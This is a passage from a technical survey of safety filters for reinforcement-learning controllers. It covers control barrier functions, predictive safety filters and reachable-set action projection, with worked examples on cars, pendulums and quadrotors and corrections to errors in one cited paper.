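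The model consists of a rough nominal part and an unknown remainder, which a Gaussian process estimates from recorded steps. The filter uses a value for the remainder that is k standard deviations less favourable than the estimate. Because the computation needed to fit the Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points, the method uses only the latest 1,000 or so.

The quadratic program also contains a slack variable, which allows violations of the barrier condition but penalizes them with a weight of about 10¹². The slack ensures that the program has a solution even when the action limits rule out every safe action. If the slack never exceeds ε, the system stays within the slightly larger set h ≥ −ε/η. For example, with η = 0.1, a slack of 1 cm per step can add up to an overshoot of 10 cm.

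The guarantee is probabilistic. With k = 2, the error bound holds with 95% confidence in any one state, but the proof requires it to hold in all visited states at once.

In the first simulation, the pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright. The nominal model used a mass and length 40% above the true values. Cheng and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, with and without the filter. The filtered agents never left the safe region during training, while the unfiltered ones severely violated the limit. Under the first filtered policy, small corrections from the filter held the pendulum near the edge of the safe region. By the end of training, the filter no longer intervened.

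In the second simulation, the agent controlled the acceleration of the fourth of five cars in a line. The reward favoured low fuel use and gaps of more than 3 m, and the filter enforced a minimum gap of 2 m. The agent had a crude model of its own car and an inaccurate one of the neighbouring drivers, and random noise disturbed every car's acceleration. There were no violations with the filter, but almost all trials without it had collisions, even late in training.

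The filter also appeared to speed up learning. On the pendulum, both filtered agents quickly came close to the optimal controller, while the unfiltered agents did so only sometimes and more slowly. In traffic, filtered TRPO learned faster than plain TRPO and ended with a higher reward. DDPG found no good driving policy with or without the filter, but the filtered version remained safe.

Part of the gain may come from a second network that predicts the filter's corrections. Suppose the agent proposes to drive into an obstacle and the filter steers around it. An ordinary learning update would still start from the proposal to hit the obstacle. Cheng and colleagues therefore add all earlier corrections to the new proposal, so that learning starts from what the system actually did. Computing this sum exactly would require every earlier policy and one quadratic program for each, so they train a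 network to approximate it:

executed action = policy output + predicted earlier corrections + new correction

The quadratic program computes the new correction last, so a wrong prediction can reduce performance but does not weaken the safety guarantee. The experiments compare only the complete method with unfiltered agents, so they do not show how much the projection alone speeds up learning.

*CBF-RL* (2025) removes the filter after training. A humanoid robot learned to climb stairs with filtered actions and extra rewards for safe behaviour, and then climbed them without a filter. Without the filter, the robot doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem at every control step, but its safety depends on what the policy has learned, as with penalty methods.

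### Why a valid barrier function is hard to find

Cheng and colleagues call the assumption of a valid h significant, and their pendulum example shows why. An angle limit of 1 radian describes only a constraint set, which includes states where the pendulum swings outwards too fast for any allowed torque to stop it before it passes the limit.

A limit on position alone also causes a problem for the projection itself. If h is the car's distance d from the wall, its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the acceleration. The vector p is then zero, and the filter has nothing to adjust. Ames and colleagues note that most safety constraints on robots have this problem. They solve it with exponential control barrier functions, which constrain the first derivative of h that the action does affect. For the car this is the second derivative, −a, and one version of the condition is

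a ≤ λ²d − 2λv,

where λ sets how quickly the car may approach the wall. With λ = 1 per second, the limit at 10 m and 5 m/s is zero, so the filter cancels the proposed acceleration. If the policy keeps asking for more, the filter brakes gradually, by at most about 1.84 m/s², and the car never reaches the wall. With λ = 2, the initial limit is +20 m/s², so the filter does nothing. A car that keeps rolling at 5 m/s first meets the limit 5 m from the wall. By then it needs 6.25 m to stop, and the quadratic program soon demands more braking than the car has.

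Action limits can make any barrier program infeasible in this way. In the numerical example, if the first component cannot exceed 1 and the second cannot exceed 0.9, then p·a is at most 2.8, so no action reaches the required 3. Barrier functions can also conflict with each other. For example, the fourth car in the line may have to brake for the car ahead while the car behind is too close for it to slow down. A slack variable lets the solver return an answer in such cases, but the answer isn't safe.

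The engineer therefore needs a smaller set in which a safe action always exists within the limits. Ames and colleagues describe two ways to find one. The first builds h from a simulated backup controller. The second is sum-of-squares programming, which uses the fact that a polynomial that is a sum of squares cannot be negative. The engineer writes h as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, supplies a controller that respects the action limits, and requires certain expressions to be sums of squares. One ensures that h is negative wherever the system breaks a safety rule. Another ensures that the supplied controller satisfies the barrier condition throughout the set.

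The sum-of-squares condition turns an inequality over infinitely many states into a search for a matrix. A polynomial is a sum of squares if it equals zᵀQz, where z lists all products of the state variables up to half the polynomial's degree and Q is a positive semidefinite matrix. For degree six, z has 10 entries with two state variables, 84 with six and 455 with twelve, so Q has 55, 3,570 and 103,740 independent entries, respectively. At a fixed degree this growth is polynomial, much slower than the exponential growth of a grid, but large systems still require a lot of computation.

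A higher polynomial degree requires more computation, and even small systems may need one. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-variable test system that reportedly has no barrier function of this type below degree six. Sum-of-squares methods also generally need polynomial dynamics. Standard solvers cannot find h and the auxiliary polynomials together, because h is multiplied by some of them and both are unknown. The usual procedure fixes one, solves for the other and repeats. Researchers have used this procedure to compute barrier functions for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control.

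Moving obstacles are a further difficulty, which Krasowski and colleagues single out. For cruise control, Ames and colleagues use h = D − τv, where D is the distance to the car ahead, v is the follower's speed and τ is the minimum time gap. Since h contains the speed, the acceleration appears in its first derivative, and with α(h) = h the condition is

a ≤ (v_lead − v + h)/τ.

Suppose the follower drives at 20 m/s, 45 m behind, with τ = 2 s, so that h = 5. If the car ahead also drives at 20 m/s, the follower may accelerate by up to 2.5 m/s². If the car ahead drives at 10 m/s, the follower must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, which is impossible if its brakes can deliver at most 2 m/s². Whether h is valid therefore depends on how the other driver may behave, and the engineer has to bound that behaviour in advance.

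### Learned barrier functions

A neural network can represent a barrier function that has no known formula. Training penalises the network at sampled states where it violates the barrier conditions. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that this covers only the samples, so a formal proof for the whole state space has to follow. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) concludes that learned certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden", since verifying neural networks is itself a hard problem.

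Vertovec and colleagues try to reduce the computation this proof needs. They divide the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) and compute linear upper and lower bounds on the network, its gradient and the dynamics in each one. The bounds are often tight enough to prove that the set contains no unsafe states and that some allowed action satisfies the barrier condition. If they are too loose to settle this, the program splits the simplex in two and repeats the check.

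All six networks in the experiments passed. Verifying one with two hidden layers of 64 neurons took 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 seconds using dReal, a general-purpose solver. Verifying a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons took 145 seconds, while dReal timed out. The slowest proof took 36 minutes and about three million simplices, although its network also had only two layers of 64 neurons.

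These gains have more to do with network size than with state dimension. The test systems include several with two state variables and a cart balancing a pole, which has four. Halving the width of the pieces along every axis multiplies their number by 16 in four dimensions and by 4,096 in twelve. The model also has no disturbances, so the proofs establish control-invariance but not robust control-invariance.

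*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) reaches far higher dimensions by using monotonicity, a property of some systems. A system is monotone if raising any state variable or input never lowers any state variable later. The paper's example is a road network, where letting more cars in never leads to fewer cars on any section. Raising a variable must also never make an unsafe state safe. A cap on traffic density meets this requirement.

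For such systems, Alavi and colleagues prove that whenever a safety certificate exists, a monotone one exists too. They train a network that is monotone by construction. To verify it over a box of states, they only need to check the box's lowest and highest corners, because every other state lies between them.

On a population model, the method needed 9 simulator queries in two dimensions and 107 in 100 dimensions. Two methods that did not use monotonicity failed to converge within 12 hours in three dimensions. The largest system, an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables, took 13,666 queries and about 13 minutes. Other systems were slower. For example, a 1,000-variable model of ribosomes moving along RNA took nearly four hours. The proof that the number of queries grows only linearly with the dimension also assumes that the number of boxes does not increase with it.

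Many robot tasks do not have this structure. When a drone must avoid a pillar, the positions to the left and right of the pillar are safe and those in between are unsafe, so the unsafe set does not meet the requirement. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be part of a larger monotone system, but they tested only systems that were already monotone. Their method also has not yet been used to project the actions of a separately learned policy. It either verifies a system under all allowed inputs or trains a controller together with its certificate.

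## Projecting actions by planning a route to safety

A barrier function needs a formula for a set in which a safe action always exists, and for many systems no such formula is known. A predictive safety filter needs such a set only as the destination of a short plan. Before each action, it searches for a sequence of actions that ends somewhere safe, such as at a standstill, and whose first action is as close as possible to the one the policy proposed. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) developed a version for nonlinear systems whose model comes from data, and tested it on a pendulum and a quadrotor in simulation. The filter doesn't require a large invariant set to be computed in advance, but it has to solve a planning problem at every time step.

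### The planning problem

Write a for the proposed action, x for the current state and N for the horizon, counted in time steps. The filter solves

minimise ‖a − u₀‖ over all action sequences u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1}

subject to these constraints:

- x₀ = x: the plan starts in the current state.
- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ): each planned state follows from the previous one according to the model f.
- xᵢ ∈ X: every planned state lies in the constraint set X.
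- uᵢ ∈ U: every planned action is within the limits of the motors or brakes.
- (xᵢ, uᵢ) ∈ Z: the plan uses only states and actions for which the model is accurate.
- x_N ∈ T: the plan ends in the terminal set T.

The terminal set T comes with a controller that can start from any state in T and keep the system in the constraint set forever. For a car, T could be the set of states in which the car is stationary, and the controller could hold the brake.

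The filter executes u₀ and then plans again from the next state. This is model predictive control, which engineers normally use to optimise performance. Here the objective depends only on the first action, and the rest of the plan just has to reach T. The filter leaves a proposed action unchanged if some valid plan begins with it.

### How a long plan makes up for a small terminal set

The car in the earlier example is 10 m from the wall, approaching it at 5 m/s, and can brake at up to 2 m/s². Let T contain only the states in which the car is stopped in front of the wall. Each planned acceleration lasts one second, and the car must not roll backwards.

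A two-step horizon allows no valid plan, because two seconds of braking remove only 4 m/s. The filter therefore cannot prove any action safe, even though the car is in no danger. With three steps, the first action can be at most −1 m/s², since the other two can remove at most 4 m/s. With four steps, the limit rises to −0.5 m/s², and the plan is −0.5, −2, −2, −0.5, which stops the car exactly at the wall. Adding more steps does not raise it further. The largest invariant set allowed −0.43 m/s², slightly more than the plan does, because the plan can change the acceleration only once per second.

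The states from which a valid plan exists thus act as the filter's safe set, although the filter never computes this set explicitly. The set grows with the planning horizon until it nearly fills the largest control-invariant set. The planner can also use a better terminal set. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues, 2021) used planned backup trajectories to extend a precomputed safe set in real time for a miniature race car.

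### The last plan as a fallback

Suppose the car executes −0.5 m/s² and the filter then finds no new four-step plan. The old plan's three remaining actions are −2, −2 and −0.5. If the model is exact, the car is where the plan predicted, so these actions still stop it in time. The terminal controller then holds the brake.

The same argument works for any system. If the filter finds a plan at one time step, the remainder of that plan is a valid plan with N − 1 steps at the next step. The filter can therefore fail N − 1 times in a row and the system will still reach T, where the terminal controller takes over. Meanwhile, the filter keeps searching for a full-length plan, and the count of failures restarts whenever it finds one. As long as there is a valid plan at the start, the system always follows either a valid plan or the terminal controller, so it never leaves the constraint set.

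A planning problem is recursively feasible if a solution now guarantees a solution at the next step. When the terminal set T is control-invariant, the full-length problem has this property, because one action of the terminal controller can be added to the remainder of the old plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger place a weaker condition on T. Their terminal set for the pendulum contains all states within 30° of hanging straight down and moving at no more than 30° per second, and the terminal controller applies no torque. A pendulum at 30° that is still swinging outwards leaves this set at the next step, but it soon swings back without violating any constraints. A full-length plan may not exist in the meantime, so the algorithm solves the problem again with a horizon of N − 1, then N − 2, and so on.

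### Leaving room for errors

A real system drifts away from its plan, so a plan that just touches a limit is not safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the constraints along the plan. They multiply the limits on states and actions at step i by 1 − εᵢ, where

εᵢ = ε(1 + r + r² + … + rⁱ⁻¹), with r = √ρ.

The parameter ε sets how much margin each step adds, and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly a feedback controller can bring the system back to its planned path. If ρ is near 0, the controller needs only one step to do this, so the limits hardly tighten after that. If ρ is near 1, errors persist and the limits keep tightening.

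The loss can be large. For the pendulum, ρ = 0.999, ε = 0.02 and N = 50. The formula shrinks the limits by half after 25 steps and by almost 99% after 50, so the terminal set extends less than half a degree to either side instead of 30°. For the quadrotor, with ε = 0.01 and N = 20, the limits shrink by about 20%.

A tube is a more direct way to leave room. It is an over-approximation of the reachable set at each step of the plan, and all of it has to satisfy the constraints. To keep it narrow, the planner assumes that a feedback controller will correct deviations:

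executed action = planned action + K · (actual state − planned state)

The matrix K determines how strongly the controller reacts. Its corrections use some of the available force, so the limits on planned actions shrink too.

The width of the tube depends heavily on feedback. Suppose each step adds an error of up to 0.1 m. If feedback halves the existing error at every step, the tube never extends more than 0.2 m to either side of the plan. If the system is unstable and errors grow by 20% per step, the tube extends 2.6 m to either side after ten steps. In a corridor that leaves 1 m on either side, no plan longer than six steps would then pass the check. A longer horizon gives the system more time to reach T but also lets more error accumulate.

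### Where the guarantee is only probabilistic

The tightening has to cover the model error, and a model fitted to data rarely comes with a hard bound on it. Wabersich and Zeilinger use Bayesian regression, which gives a probability distribution over possible models, and explain that a Gaussian process can take its place. In both cases the error stays within the computed bounds only with a chosen probability p. The theorem therefore guarantees that

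Pr(no constraint violation at any time step) ≥ p,

with p = 0.95 for the pendulum and 0.9 for the quadrotor. The Gaussian-process version also assumes that the true dynamics are smooth in a specific mathematical sense. Raising p enlarges the error bounds, so the filter permits less exploration.

The experiments satisfy the theorem's conditions only approximately. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but its constants are hard to compute, so Wabersich and Zeilinger chose ρ and ε by simulating models drawn from the fitted distribution. For the pendulum, the 95% error bound holds for each state and action separately, not for all of them at once, as in the barrier-function filter of Cheng and colleagues.

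Three years later, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warned that even minor deviations from the model assumptions can make such a filter fail. They added a second planning problem that permits constraint violations but penalises them. This problem always has a solution, and its solution steers the system back towards states from which the original filter works. The method has to solve this additional optimisation problem at each step.

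### Tests on a pendulum and a quadrotor

The pendulum had to swing from hanging to upright without passing 190°, a limit that ruled out tipping over the top. Over 120 episodes, the learning algorithm adjusted the two times at which the motor torque switched. Without the filter, the algorithm found a swing-up but far exceeded the angle limit along the way. The filter planned 50 steps of 0.02 seconds, so it let the pendulum rise only while the pendulum could still return to hanging within one second.

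At first, the filter's model was based on ten data points recorded near the hanging position, and the pendulum moved cautiously. After the model was refitted to 18,000 points, the filter allowed a complete swing-up. An earlier version of the paper, *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), used slightly different limits and only 20 steps. In that version, the pendulum reached the top after eight episodes without a violation, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved.

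The quadrotor had to fly from a height of 3.5 m to a target 0.2 m above the ground, without sinking below 0.175 m or exceeding a vertical speed of 1 m/s. The simulated quadrotor has 12 state variables, but the filter's model uses only ten because a separate controller handles the motors. The terminal set was any height above 1.5 m, from which a simple controller could continue safely. The quadrotor touched the ground many times without the filter, but violated no constraint in 240 episodes with it. The learning objective also penalised interventions, and along the best trajectory the filter never had to intervene.

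### The cost of planning at every step

A solver that treats both states and actions as unknowns has N · (n + m) unknowns, where n is the state dimension and m is the number of action components. That is 150 for the pendulum and 260 for the quadrotor, compared with four in the barrier-function program for a quadrotor.

If the model and all constraints are linear, the problem is a convex quadratic program. A nonlinear model makes the set of valid plans non-convex. The solver starts from a guess and improves it step by step, so it may miss a smaller correction or fail to find a valid plan that exists. For example, if the first guess takes a drone past a pillar on the left, the solver may never find a route on the right. Such errors make the filter more conservative but not unsafe, because any valid plan is sufficient and the previous plan remains available.

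In *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) report that the computation needed to solve their planning problem is proportional to N³(n + m + c)³, where N is the horizon and n, m and c are the numbers of states, actions and constraints. Doubling the horizon multiplies the computation by eight. Going from 2 states and 1 action to 12 states and 4 actions multiplies it by about 150, if the number of constraints grows in proportion. The same increase in states would multiply the size of a grid with 31 points per axis by 8 × 10¹⁴. Planning thus avoids the exponential growth of Hamilton-Jacobi methods, but the solver has to finish within each time step.

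For the pendulum, Wabersich and Zeilinger report only that the solver ran in real time, which means within 20 milliseconds at their sampling rate. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) move much of the computation to training. They learn the coefficients of a quadratic program by reinforcement learning instead of deriving them from a model, and can still certify the resulting filter. In their simulations, it needed less computation per step than a conventional predictive filter and intervened less.

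### Planning with an ensemble of neural networks

X-MPSC, a method by Gronauer and colleagues, uses five small neural networks as the model, all trained on the same data. Each network predicts the next state and its uncertainty, which gives five tubes for every plan. All five tubes must stay within the constraints and end in the terminal set. Where data are scarce, their predictions tend to differ, and a single outlier is enough to reject a plan.

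Training starts from 8,000 time steps recorded with a weak but safe controller, which is less than three minutes of operation at 50 steps per second. The terminal set initially covers the starting states, then grows to enclose states from which the solver has found valid plans. This growth is delayed so that the networks can learn about new regions first. The enclosure is an estimate, with no proof that every state in it is safe.

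The four tasks were a pendulum (2 state variables), a cart balancing a pole (4), a two-joint arm (8) and a drone (12). X-MPSC generally caused far fewer violations than five other safe learning methods, though one of them came close on the drone. Adding a rough physical model with parameters 20% off reduced violations by roughly another factor of ten, leaving none on the pendulum and nearly none on the drone. In most cases, the solver failed to find a plan in at most 2% of steps, but in the worst case, on the arm, it failed in about 39%.

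In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) trace many of the remaining failures to plans that exploit errors in the networks. Their filter, UPSi, adds a constraint that keeps plans in regions where the networks agree. They prove that its tubes contain every possible state if the networks are unbiased and do not underestimate the noise in those regions. When they checked this on the cart and pole, the tubes contained all 100,000 simulated trajectories.

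The version used for learning omits the feedback controller and the allowance for linearisation errors, so it has no formal guarantee. It still caused fewer violations than X-MPSC, especially on the cart and the drone. The table compares the two during training and gives solve times as the range of averages over eight runs.

| Task | State dimension | UPSi horizon | Steps without a plan, UPSi | Steps without a plan, X-MPSC | Solve time, UPSi | Solve time, X-MPSC |
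|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 10 | 0.04% | 0.56% | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.25–0.96 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 15 | 0.75% | 7.15% | 0.27–1.7 s | 0.41–9.1 s |
| Drone | 12 | 9 | 0.42% | 0.65% | 10–26 s | 4.7–37 s |

The two filters use different solvers, so small differences in their run times mean little. But both need at least several seconds to choose one action, even though the drone only had to rise from 0.5 m to 1 m without tilting more than 10°. That is too slow to control a real drone in flight, though it is workable in simulation.

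Computing the tubes probably takes much of this time. Wabersich and Zeilinger can compute their tightening factors in advance, so their problem is about as hard to solve as one without uncertainty. But a tube depends on the plan, so the solver has to recompute the tube whenever it adjusts an action. In twelve dimensions, the ellipsoid describing one cross-section of a tube has 78 independent shape parameters, and X-MPSC computes five such ellipsoids per planned step.

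### Filtering a choice of manoeuvres

A filter that stays close to one proposal can leave a system safe but stuck. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) studies a car that can park in any of four spaces. The policy proposes four trajectories, each with a probability, which together define a mixture of four bell-shaped distributions. The filter looks for the valid trajectory with the highest density under this mixture, so it can switch to another space when a wall blocks the preferred one.

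In 50 scenarios with such a wall, a filter that followed only the most likely trajectory never reached a space. The mixture filter succeeded in 48 with a horizon of 10 steps and in all 50 with 20. Without the wall, the simpler filter failed every time with 10 steps but succeeded every time with 20, while the mixture filter succeeded 50 times with 10 steps and 49 times with 20. At 20 steps, the mixture filter took about 80 milliseconds per decision on a desktop computer, just within the car's 100-millisecond time step.

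Neither filter caused a collision, although the planning problem has no terminal set and therefore no guarantee of recursive feasibility. The vehicle model, which has four state variables, probably helped because it lets the car stop within a single time step, so a safe plan was almost always available. A car that needs several seconds to brake could reach the end of a collision-free plan going too fast to stop in time.

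## Projecting actions with reachable sets

A predictive filter that plans with tubes has to recompute the tube whenever its solver adjusts an action. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection Using Reachability Analysis*, Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2023) avoid this by computing the reachable set once for all allowed actions, as a formula that keeps the action as a variable. The filter uses this formula to find which actions could lead into an obstacle, then projects the proposed action onto the remaining ones. The method needs neither a grid over the state space nor a barrier function. They tested it on a small race car, in simulated traffic and on two simulated quadrotors.

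The method covers nonlinear systems with bounded disturbances. Obstacles may move, provided the filter can predict every place they might occupy. Each obstacle is a polytope (a region with flat faces, such as a box) or a union of polytopes.

### Sets that a computer can store

A program needs a way to describe a reachable set with a limited number of values. A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_p, called generators. It contains all points

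c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + β_p g_p

where each factor β lies between −1 and 1. Two generators in a plane give a parallelogram, and each further one adds a pair of parallel sides. A box in twelve dimensions has 4,096 corners, but as a zonotope it needs only a centre and 12 generators, or 156 numbers.

Zonotopes suit linear models especially well because predicting one step of a linear system takes only two operations. To multiply a zonotope by a matrix, the program multiplies the centre and each generator by that matrix. To add a disturbance, it adds the two centres and appends the disturbance's generators to the list.

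However, every zonotope is convex and symmetric about its centre, while the reachable sets of nonlinear systems are often curved. For example, a car that can choose any steering angle can reach any point in a bent strip, and a zonotope around that strip also covers places the car cannot reach. Polynomial zonotopes fit such shapes better because they also allow terms with products and powers of the factors, such as α₁α₂g or α₁²g.

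The filter uses this format to separate the factors α, which describe the action it can choose, from the factors β, which describe disturbances and approximation errors it cannot choose.

### One formula for every action

Kochdumper and colleagues illustrate the method with a system that has two state variables and two action components:

rate of change of x₁ = 4 + 2x₂u₁ + w
rate of change of x₂ = 1.7 + u₁u₂

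The system starts at (0, 0), the disturbance w lies between −0.01 and 0.01, and the action stays constant for one second. The action's components are u₁, which may range from −1 to 0, and u₂, which may range from 0 to 2. These ranges can be written as u₁ = −0.5 + 0.5α₁ and u₂ = 1 + α₂, where the factors α₁ and α₂ lie between −1 and 1.

To keep the action in the formula, the method treats u₁ and u₂ as two extra state variables that never change. The starting set then contains the initial state combined with every allowed action. The reachability algorithm replaces the dynamics with a polynomial plus an error set large enough to cover the difference, and it keeps track of the α factors throughout. After one second, the result is

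x₁ = 3.4 + 0.34α₁ + 0.25α₂ − 0.49α₁α₂ + 0.25α₁² + 0.25α₁²α₂ + 0.1β
x₂ = 1.2 + 0.5α₁ − 0.5α₂ + 0.5α₁α₂

This system is simple enough to check by hand. Since x₂ changes at a constant rate, it reaches 1.7 + u₁u₂ after one second, and inserting the factors gives exactly the second line. The same calculation for x₁, without the disturbance, gives 4 + 1.7u₁ + u₁²u₂. Inserting the factors here gives the coefficients 0.35 and −0.5, where the formula has 0.34 and −0.49. The term 0.1β covers such differences as well as the disturbance.

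Suppose the policy proposes α = (0.3, 0), which is the action (−0.35, 1). Inserting these values leaves only β undetermined, so x₁ lies between 3.42 and 3.62, and x₂ is 1.35.

### Turning an obstacle into a constraint

The obstacle in the example consists of all states with

4x₁ + x₂ ≥ 14 and x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 8.

The obstacle fills the area to the upper right of a corner at (3.2, 1.2). For the proposed action, 4x₁ + x₂ is at least 15.0 and x₁ + 4x₂ is at least 8.8, so the system would end up inside the obstacle whatever the disturbance.

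A state is outside the obstacle if it breaks at least one of the two inequalities. The system can therefore pass to the left of the obstacle, with 4x₁ + x₂ below 14, or underneath it, with x₁ + 4x₂ below 8. Inserting the formulas for x₁ and x₂, with β at its worst value of 1, turns these options into conditions on the action:

pass left: 1.86α₁ + 0.5α₂ − 1.46α₁α₂ + α₁² + α₁²α₂ ≤ −1.2
pass underneath: 2.34α₁ − 1.75α₂ + 1.51α₁α₂ + 0.25α₁² + 0.25α₁²α₂ ≤ −0.3

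Projection then means minimising (α₁ − 0.3)² + α₂² subject to at least one of these conditions.

The paper gives (0.04, 0.2) as the solution, but this point does not satisfy the printed conditions. For passing underneath, the left-hand side is

0.0936 − 0.35 + 0.0121 + 0.0004 + 0.0001 ≈ −0.24,

which is above −0.3. Passing left fails by a wider margin. To find the correct point, we can solve the condition for passing underneath for α₂ along its edge:

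α₂ = (0.3 + 2.34α₁ + 0.25α₁²) / (1.75 − 1.51α₁ − 0.25α₁²)

The point on this curve closest to (0.3, 0) is about (0.012, 0.19). There the left-hand side is 0.0281 − 0.3325 + 0.0034 ≈ −0.301, so the condition holds. The correction is 0.34 long, while passing left would need a correction of about 0.86. The executed action is (−0.494, 1.19) instead of (−0.35, 1).

The error in the printed solution does not affect the method. The stated disturbance can shift x₁ by only 0.01 in one second, so even the printed action would avoid the obstacle. But the computed set allows for a shift of 0.1, and the filter accepts only actions that are safe for the whole set.

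The filter measures distance in α rather than in the original action. Because u₁ has half the range of u₂, a given change in u₁ counts twice as much as the same change in u₂. An engineer who wants a different weighting has to rescale the factors.

### Why obstacles make the problem mixed-integer

Ordinary constraints must all hold, but here the solver has to choose between passing left and passing underneath. The optimisation problem represents this choice with variables that can only be 0 or 1, and combining these with continuous variables makes it a mixed-integer problem.

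The filter divides the horizon into short time intervals and computes a reachable set for each. Every overlap between one of these sets and an obstacle adds a group of alternatives, and the action has to satisfy at least one from each group. If the sets for 20 intervals overlap a rectangular obstacle, there are 4²⁰ combinations, or about a trillion. Solvers can usually rule out most of them early, but mixed-integer optimisation is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. This difficulty comes from the obstacles and time intervals, so it can arise even when the state dimension is low.

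In return, the filter can work with non-convex sets of safe actions. When the drone is heading towards a pillar, the filter keeps the safe actions that pass on either side and returns the one closest to the action the policy proposed.

### Longer manoeuvres and real vehicles

If the filter must hold a single action for the whole horizon, it often has no safe option. It can instead divide the horizon into segments and choose a separate action for each, but using two segments doubles the number of unknowns. It can also let the action follow a quadratic curve over time, which avoids abrupt changes but reaches fewer states in the paper's example. The policy has to propose manoeuvres of the same type. The filter executes only the first part of the manoeuvre before it plans again.

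The reachable set describes a reference point on the vehicle, but every part of the vehicle must avoid the obstacle. The method therefore replaces the reachable set with the set of all points the vehicle might occupy. This adds factors for the position of a point on the vehicle's body, and the conditions must hold for every value of these factors.

Kochdumper and colleagues show how to eliminate such a factor, but their printed example contains an error. They require α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₁²α₃ ≤ 1.5 for every α₃ between −1 and 1. The worst case is α₃ = 1, which gives α₁² + α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0.5. The paper prints ≥ instead of ≤, which would allow α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, where the original expression can reach 3.

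### Faster projections and what they give up

The paper describes three main ways to save computing time, all of which make the filter more conservative.

The first is to remove the products of factors by enclosing each polynomial zonotope in an ordinary zonotope. The conditions become linear, and if the solver minimises the sum of absolute changes instead of the squared distance, the problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program. Every action this program accepts satisfies the original conditions, but it rejects some actions that they allow.

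In the example, replacing every product and power with its worst value changes the condition for passing underneath to 2.34α₁ − 1.75α₂ ≤ −2.31. The closest solution is then about (−0.99, 0), a correction of 1.29 instead of 0.34. Passing left becomes impossible, because it would require 1.86α₁ + 0.5α₂ ≤ −4.66 and the left-hand side cannot go below −2.36. Kochdumper and colleagues describe the linear program's solutions as close to optimal. This is more plausible when the horizon is short or the range of actions is small, because the products then contribute little. The filter can also check the proposed action against the original conditions first, so that the simplification affects only actions that need correcting.

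Constraint grouping merges similar conditions, which often arise when consecutive reachable sets overlap the same obstacle. The paper gives this pair:

1.1α₁ + 0.7α₁α₂ ≤ 0.3
1.3α₁ + 0.5α₁α₂ ≤ 0.3

The merged condition uses the average coefficients, 1.2 and 0.6. Each original coefficient differs from its average by 0.1, so the limit has to fall from 0.3 to 0.1 to cover both conditions in the worst case. With α₂ = 0, the original pair allows α₁ up to 0.23, while the merged condition allows it only up to 0.08. Grouping also reduces the number of yes-or-no choices.

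With precomputation, the program computes reachable sets for whole regions of starting states before deployment, and at run time the filter extracts the part that belongs to the current state. Large starting regions make the enclosure less accurate, so the engineer has to divide the state space into small regions. The number of regions grows exponentially with the state dimension, and the paper calls this approach unsuitable for high-dimensional systems.

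A car's dynamics do not depend on its position or heading, and this symmetry means that only the remaining variables need to be divided. The quadrotor in a vertical plane still required 256 sets. Its dynamics do not depend on its position, which leaves four variables, and dividing each into four pieces would give 256 sets. With nine such variables, the same resolution would require 262,144 sets.

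Even without these shortcuts, Kochdumper and colleagues identify four sources of conservatism:

- The computed reachable set is larger than the true one.
- The approximation error has to cover all allowed actions at once, although a single action would need a smaller allowance.
- To account for uncertainty, the method pushes each face of an obstacle outwards separately, which can enlarge the obstacle more than necessary.
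- The chosen type of manoeuvre, such as two constant segments, excludes other manoeuvres that may be safe.

They point out that all four can be made as small as desired, for example with shorter time steps, smaller sets or more segments. But these remedies take more computing time, and the number of smaller sets again grows exponentially with the number of axes if every axis has to be split.

### Tests on cars and a quadrotor

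The table lists the four test systems. The times cover only the optimisation, because the reachable sets were precomputed in every case.

| Test system | State dimension | Horizon | Precomputed sets | Average time per projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1tenth race car | 5 | 2 s | 5 | 0.14 s |
| Car in traffic | 4 | 0.8 s | 60 | 0.043 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 0.5 s | 256 | 0.004 s |
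| Quadrotor in a tunnel | 10 | 3 s | 1 | not reported |

The F1tenth car was a physical vehicle about half a metre long, with a six-core processor on board. Kochdumper and colleagues checked the model against recorded drives to obtain bounds on the disturbance and the measurement errors. They trained the policy without the filter on four maps that resembled the test course. On the test course, the car hit an obstacle without the filter, but avoided it and reached the goal with the filter. This shows that the method can run on a vehicle's own hardware, although the car's speed was limited to 0.5 m/s. At that speed, the car moves at most 7 cm during an average projection, while a car at 30 m/s would cover more than 4 m.

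The filter can account for this delay by reserving a fixed computing time, predicting all states the system could reach during that time, and using them as the starting set. If the solver doesn't finish in time, the filter continues with the previous safe plan or switches to a failsafe manoeuvre.

The traffic tests used 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of motion-planning problems for automated vehicles. Another program predicted every place that other road users could occupy while obeying traffic rules. The policy collided in 10 scenarios without the filter and in none with it. With the filter, it reached its goal in 1,925 scenarios, compared with 1,907 without it. With constraint grouping, the average projection time fell from 0.043 to 0.035 seconds, and the car reached its goal in one fewer scenario.

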